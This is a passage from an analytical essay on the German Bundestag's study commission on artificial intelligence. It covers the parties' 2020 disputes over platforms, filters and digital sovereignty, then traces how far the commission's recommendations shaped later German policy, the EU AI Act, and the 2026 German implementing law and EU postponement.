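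The group nevertheless considered research the most urgent task. Nobody had systematically studied whether social media in Germany and Europe kept users in filter bubbles, where they mostly saw opinions like their own, or what the long-term effects were. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU agreed in the debate, saying that politicians could set the right rules only if they understood how people formed opinions online.

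This caution is reasonable because the media group thought that showing users opposing views might divide them further instead of broadening their outlook. If so, a law requiring varied news feeds could do harm. But the Greens could reply that the platforms hold the data researchers need and have little incentive to share it quickly. Rules on disclosure and access to data are useful whatever the research finds, so lawmakers could introduce them at once and wait for better evidence before telling platforms how to rank posts.

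Hoffmann pointed out that the majority's proposals included a digital tax, suggested by the media group to preserve a variety of media, but did not explain what it would look like.

### The AfD and automated censorship

Felser also worried about the power of platforms, but his fear was that they would remove too much. He saw free speech threatened by AI that suppressed unwanted statements and shut unpopular authors out of public debate. As an example, he said that Twitter had temporarily blocked the American president on election day. Someone from the SPD called out that this was right. Durz, who quoted Twitter's message, described a milder step, a notice that some of a tweet's content was disputed and might be misleading about an election.

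The media group's findings support Felser's concern better than his example does. The group concluded that filters could not reliably recognise hate speech, particularly when it involved irony, parody, quotation or the language of a social group. It insisted that future filters must not block acceptable comments. It also strongly advised against using AI routinely to stop copyright violations without human checks, because a program can recognise a piece of music but not whether someone is allowed to use it. German law gave platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove or block content that was probably illegal, and they relied partly on algorithms because they received so many comments a day.

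Joana Cotar of the AfD chaired this group, and Jongen was also a member. But the AfD had only two of its thirteen seats, so the warnings about filters must have had support from other parliamentary groups too.

The Greens and the AfD were therefore both concerned that large foreign companies decide by hidden criteria what people in Germany read. Requiring the companies to disclose their criteria would help with both parties' concerns, as would a right to have a person review a deletion. False claims that break no law are harder to deal with. If a platform shows them to fewer people, the Greens might consider that a sensible protection, while the AfD might call it censorship. Doing nothing would not be neutral either, because every news feed ranks some posts above others. Felser did not want foreign companies or the German government to have this power, but he did not say who should. One possibility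 was the state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasters independently of the government and which the media group wanted to modernise.

### Additional opinions and a common denominator

Felser said the AfD had brought four priorities into the commission: free speech, digital sovereignty, education and the Mittelstand (Germany's small and medium-sized companies). He wanted to protect these companies from the large technology groups and prepare them to use AI. He said the AfD had attached "several" additional opinions to the report, but did not say which subjects they covered.

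The AfD was close to the majority on at least two of the four priorities. The project group on the economy had identified a lack of technological sovereignty in computing power and cloud services as a key problem. It had also proposed advice centres, AI trainers and training courses for the Mittelstand.

A central AI campus was more controversial. Jongen wanted a "German MIT" and told the other groups that he would keep campaigning for it although they had rejected it. The AfD also proposed the campus in a motion, covered in the Bundestag committee report *Jetzt einen zentralen KI-Campus als Leuchtturmprojekt gründen* (2021), and argued that funding for German AI research was uncoordinated. A single campus could bring specialists together and buy expensive equipment only once, but it might also draw researchers away from existing centres.

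Felser's description of the report as the lowest common denominator is only partly right. If the members had printed only what all six groups supported, there would have been far fewer dissents. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“* (2020), the project group on mobility identified many problems and needs for regulation, and its discussions led to joint recommendations. Felser sat in this group with Löschke, so Kluckert's complaint that the AfD had contributed nothing there was aimed at him too. Felser's description does fit the general question of risk classes, which the members left open.

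### Three answers to digital dependence

Felser called Europe a "digital colony". He said Germans used American laptops, search engines and shops, and sent the data through Chinese networks. He wanted competitive European hardware, software and networks. Sitte agreed with some of his analysis but doubted this solution. She said individual AI products "made in Germany" could not compete with companies that had concentrated so much data and power, so she wanted European cooperation and quick regulation of the platform market.

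She also likened China to the United States. In her view, AI served total political surveillance in China, while American companies exploited every part of life for profit. Danyal Bayaz of the Greens explicitly rejected the idea that Europe should keep an equal distance from both. He said Europe and the United States shared values such as democracy and human rights, and proposed that they work together on speech recognition and fighting cancer.

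Each plan has a weakness. European hardware would be expensive, and Germany could hardly pay for it alone. The AfD later moved towards a joint effort when *Technologische Souveränität durch deutsches Fachwissen sichern*, by Kaufmann, Bernhard and colleagues, called for a European AI project modelled on Airbus. Regulation can limit what foreign companies do, but it does not create European competitors. Cooperation with the United States depends on who governs there, and when Bayaz spoke, two days after the US election, the winner was still unknown.

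Bayaz also described the poor state of the German government's own data, a problem that European chips or stricter rules for American platforms would not have solved. During the pandemic, the government was making economic decisions with insolvency data more than six months old, and its most recent tax data sometimes dated from 2014. Public authorities stored their data in different formats, often incompletely and without logical links.

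## What became of the disputes in German and EU policy

The commission could only make recommendations, so its influence depends on what others did with its report. The best evidence of influence is a later document that cites the report. A former member holding a relevant office or putting a point into a motion is weaker evidence, because that person may have held the same view before 2018. A later rule that only resembles a recommendation is the weakest evidence, because the Data Ethics Commission, the European Commission and several industry associations published AI proposals at about the same time, many of which overlapped.

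### A citation in the government's AI strategy

In 2020 the Greens asked the federal government 25 questions about the interim results of the commission's first three project groups, to find out early what it would do with the commission's work. As far as they knew, no government had ever taken up the recommendations of an earlier study commission on the internet, and they wanted to avoid a repeat. The government answered all the questions together in April. It said it would not act on interim reports or assess them in public, because that would pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag's debate and the revision of its own AI strategy. But it promised that all available reports from relevant bodies would feed into that revision.

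The revised strategy appeared on 2 December 2020, five weeks after the commission's report. In a separate box, the Bundesregierung (2020) wrote that it had followed the commission's work attentively and was taking up "relevant impulses" from it in every field of action, but it named no recommendations there. It credited the update to seven forums of experts from business, research, politics and society. In May 2021, when a committee discussed a motion by the FDP-Fraktion, the government repeated that it had taken the commission's recommendations into account, again without giving an example.

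The citation proves that officials knew of the report, but hardly that it changed their plans. The largest change in the strategy was an increase in planned AI spending up to 2025, from 3 to 5 billion euros. The governing parties had agreed on this in June 2020 as part of a pandemic stimulus package, almost five months before the commission reported. In 2019 the project group on the economy had already called 3 billion comparatively little, so its members may have helped build support for the increase, but the pandemic alone is enough to explain it.

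The SPD told the committee that the new strategy gave more prominence to points the commission's members had debated intensely and disagreed about, such as AI that benefits people, the climate and the common good. The government did refer to the common good, but listed it alongside competitiveness, whereas the minority in the project group on the economy had wanted support only for AI that serves the common good.

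Spending also lagged behind the plans. The Greens complained in the same meeting that only 137 million euros had been paid out in 2020, and that at this pace the 5 billion would take 35 years to spend. The government replied that about a tenth of a programme's money is normally paid out in the first year. Three years later, the Greens were still complaining that only half of the 5 billion had been used, according to the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2024).

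### Two motions, and what they took from the commission

The Bundestag first debated the AfD's motion for a central AI campus in September 2020, before the final report appeared, so the motion did not result from the report. The AfD wanted a site in southern or south-western Germany and funding tied to the size of the economy. The Bundestag's research committee considered the motion together with the commission's report on 18 November 2020, and every other group voted against the motion. The CDU/CSU preferred to develop the five existing research centres, while Die Linke and the Greens said the motion lacked a European approach.

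Several groups used this meeting to explain dissents they had not described in the plenary debate. The Greens had written one on research. They had wanted a separate project group on the subject from the start, but the commission set up only a kind of "task force", which could not invite outside experts. In their view, this made it impossible to analyse the strengths and weaknesses of German research in detail. Die Linke had dissented because the majority accepted the use of learners' personal data for personalised AI analysis. The SPD called it unbearable that an AfD dissent, by the SPD's account, claimed that asylum seekers with degrees had a lower IQ than German pupils at a Realschule, a type of secondary school.

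The FDP's motion of April 2021 contains much more of the commission's work. Three of its 18 demands repeat recommendations from the project groups almost word for word, as a comparison with the Greens' questions of 2020 shows. These demands concern competition law, support for start-ups, and anonymised government data in a machine-readable format. The first signatory was Mario Brandenburg, a member of the commission, so in this case a member demonstrably brought text from the commission into parliament.

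All the other groups rejected the motion in committee, including those whose members had helped to write these recommendations. Their votes are weak evidence of what they thought of the recommendations, because governing groups in the Bundestag routinely vote down opposition motions. The SPD argued that the government had already met several of the demands. The Greens, who were also in opposition, criticised the lack of a European initiative and were surprised that the FDP was proposing regulation. Their surprise was reasonable, because the motion asked for rules to make the results of algorithms traceable and transparent, while in the commission the FDP had opposed imposing duties in advance.

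Similarities between the report and later policy can be misleading, as competition law shows. The project group on the economy had asked for clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms, and in September 2020 the cabinet approved a bill to reform competition law for the digital economy. But in its strategy update, the government attributed parts of the bill to another body, the Commission on Competition Law 4.0, which had reported in 2019.

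### Former members in government

The FDP and the Greens entered government with the SPD in December 2021, and three of the speakers from the 2020 debate received posts. Daniela Kluckert (FDP) became a parliamentary state secretary, a kind of junior minister, at the ministry for digital affairs and transport. Brandenburg took the same rank at the research ministry in 2022. Anna Christmann (Greens) became the government's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups and its coordinator for aerospace.

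Kluckert and Brandenburg could now act on their objections, but holding government posts does not prove that they did. There is no sign that the government adopted Kluckert's plan for every ministry to introduce ten AI applications. The ministry where Brandenburg served presented an AI action plan in 2023, but he had called for more research transfer both inside and outside the commission, so the commission's influence on the plan cannot be separated from that of his party's programme. By 2026, Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU chaired the Bundestag committee responsible for the German law on the AI Act.

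### The AI Act and the disputes of 2020

In May 2021, the government told the research committee that it would not be very clever to regulate AI in Germany alone. It wanted European rules that focused on applications of AI and did not hinder innovation, a position close to the CDU/CSU's. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act a few weeks earlier, and it entered into force in August 2024.

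No EU document is known to cite the Bundestag commission's report. The White Paper cites Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government body that reported in October 2019. The Bundestag's commission was still at work when the White Paper appeared, and its report came a year after the Data Ethics Commission's, mostly too late to reach the EU's officials.

Comparing the act with the positions of 2020 can therefore show whose ideas the EU's rules resemble, but not who influenced them.

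| Dispute in 2020 | Rule in the AI Act | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before sale | Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine data and keep documentation | SPD, Die Linke |
| Levels of risk | Bans, high-risk duties, transparency duties, or no special duties | Between the White Paper and the Data Ethics Commission |
| Context of use | A list of uses determines which stand-alone systems are high-risk | CDU/CSU, partly SPD |
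| Outside inspection | For most listed uses, providers check their own systems | FDP, CDU/CSU |

The FDP lost the argument over ex ante regulation, at least in principle. The CDU/CSU could claim a partial victory, since the AI Act combines the two approaches it had treated as alternatives by assigning systems to risk classes according to their use.

Software that ranks job applicants is an example of the compromise. The act lists recruitment as high-risk. A program that only performs a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, as a ranking of applicants normally does. The provider of a high-risk program must check the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system, which is close to the disclosure duty that Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD had wanted. But no independent body has to test the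 program before it goes on sale. The SPD's "Algorithmen-TÜV" exists mainly for products such as medical devices, which independent bodies were already inspecting.

The White Paper had already treated recruitment as high-risk eight months before the commission reported, so this outcome is not strong evidence of the SPD's influence.

The act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not meet Petra Sitte's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons.

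In the November 2020 meeting, Die Linke singled out the recommendation that platforms should have to give researchers access to their data. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 contains such a duty for very large platforms, but the European Commission presented its draft only seven weeks after the report, too soon for the report to have shaped it much. On health data, members from parties as far apart as Die Linke and the CDU/CSU had agreed that patients should release their data voluntarily. A German law of 2024 departs from that recommendation, since data from electronic patient records are to be available for research unless the patient objects.

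### General-purpose models

In 2020, both supporters and opponents of risk classes judged AI by its use. This works badly for a large language model, because one company can use it to write advertisements and another to assess job applications. The Bundestag's commission had considered only systems built for particular tasks, and the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models either. Lawmakers began to consider such rules seriously as the models improved and ChatGPT, released in late 2022, introduced them to a wide public.

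Die Linke proposed the strictest solution. In a 2023 motion, it asked the government to push at EU level for an authority to check every high-risk system before sale. It also wanted the EU to treat foundation models (large models on which others build applications) like high-risk systems. The Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (2023) records that all the other groups voted against the motion in committee on 8 November 2023.

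Their reasons show how the old positions had developed. The CDU/CSU still wanted each application assessed in context first, and argued that a blanket classification made no sense within the logic of the act. For example, it considered emotion recognition sensitive when used by the police but useful in a health project with autistic children. (The final act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical purposes.) The FDP feared that companies would stop developing models in Europe, and the AfD feared that small companies could not afford the rules. The Greens also rejected the classification and wanted something more flexible. The SPD agreed with several demands for transparency and wanted providers to disclose their use of copyrighted training data.

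Ten days later, Reuters reported on a joint paper in which Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models with immediate sanctions. The three governments preferred "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Volker Wissing, the FDP digital minister in a coalition with the SPD and the Greens, told Reuters that the EU should regulate applications and not the technology. Stefan Sauer had argued for a similar approach on behalf of the CDU/CSU in 2020. Kluckert worked in Wissing's ministry, but there is no evidence that she contributed to the paper.

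The weakness of the German position was that, if only the application is regulated, a company building a recruitment tool on someone else's model is responsible for faults it may be unable to find, because it cannot examine how the model was trained. In December 2023, the EU's negotiators agreed on binding duties for model providers. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such risks when the training took more than 10^25 computing operations, regardless of how the model is used. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Germany's resistance did win a concession, as providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

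The CDU/CSU, then in opposition, had begun to call for German foundation models. Its 2023 motion asked for more computing power, with separate access for start-ups, and for the state to act as an early customer. Boris Hollas, one of the AfD's two experts on the commission, testified at the hearing in May 2024. A month later, the research committee recommended rejecting the motion, and the SPD argued that Germany should expand smaller centres as well as supercomputers.

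By late 2026, general-purpose models had gone far beyond the systems the commission had in mind. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). Within six years, AI had thus come at least near human abilities in persuasion and mathematics, which the commission's members had considered very unlikely.

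### The German law and the postponed duties

The AI Act required member states to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025. Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. The governing coalition had broken up in November 2024, and the next government, formed by the CDU/CSU and the SPD as in 2020, introduced its bill in March 2026. The Bundestag passed it on 11 June, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, dealt with it on 10 July. The law appeared in the federal law gazette on 28 July and, according to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*, took effect the next day.

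The EU sets the disputed duties that apply in advance, so the German law could not change them and mainly determines who enforces them. The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, has the central role. The financial supervisor BaFin is responsible for much of the financial sector. The agency is closer to the inspection body the SPD wanted than anything Germany had in 2020, but it supervises systems on the market and does not have to approve each one before sale.

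According to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the CDU/CSU and the SPD supported the bill in committee, the AfD and the Greens opposed it, and Die Linke abstained. The committee added a requirement to evaluate the new authorities after 18 months and again after three years. It also decided to consult people from business, research, civil society and public administration every six months. The Greens had submitted a motion asking for enough posts at the Federal Network Agency, to be filled promptly, but the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted against it (Bundestag, 2026).

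While Germany was setting up its authorities, the EU postponed the most important duties they were meant to enforce. The member states adopted the amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, on 29 June 2026 (Rat der EU, *Abstimmungsergebnis*, 2026). According to *The National Law Review*, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for recruitment software would have started. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

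The European Commission justified the delay partly by the lack of finished technical standards. The Bundestag commission's project group on mobility had foreseen this problem in 2020. The delay also provides some of the time the FDP had wanted for gaining experience, and companies can use it to test their systems voluntarily.

Die Linke had tried to stop the amendment. In a March motion, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) objected that the dangers of high-risk systems could not be postponed, since companies were already using these systems. They wanted stricter rules and a public register of the AI systems used by federal authorities. In June the Bundestag's digital committee recommended rejecting the motion, with the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voting for rejection and Die Linke and the Greens voting against. The CDU/CSU thanked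 the government for supporting the EU amendment. The SPD thought that developments in the EU had made the motion obsolete and that the German bill already fulfilled the motion's main aims.

That second argument does not fit the proposed register very well. The new German law creates only a non-public register of certain high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. Yet the commission's project group on the state had wanted authorities to classify the risk of every learning system they used. According to Lemke and colleagues, federal authorities had rated every system they classified, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk, even where the AI Act required a higher class, and had left some systems unclassified. The government could have followed the project group's recommendation without waiting for the EU.
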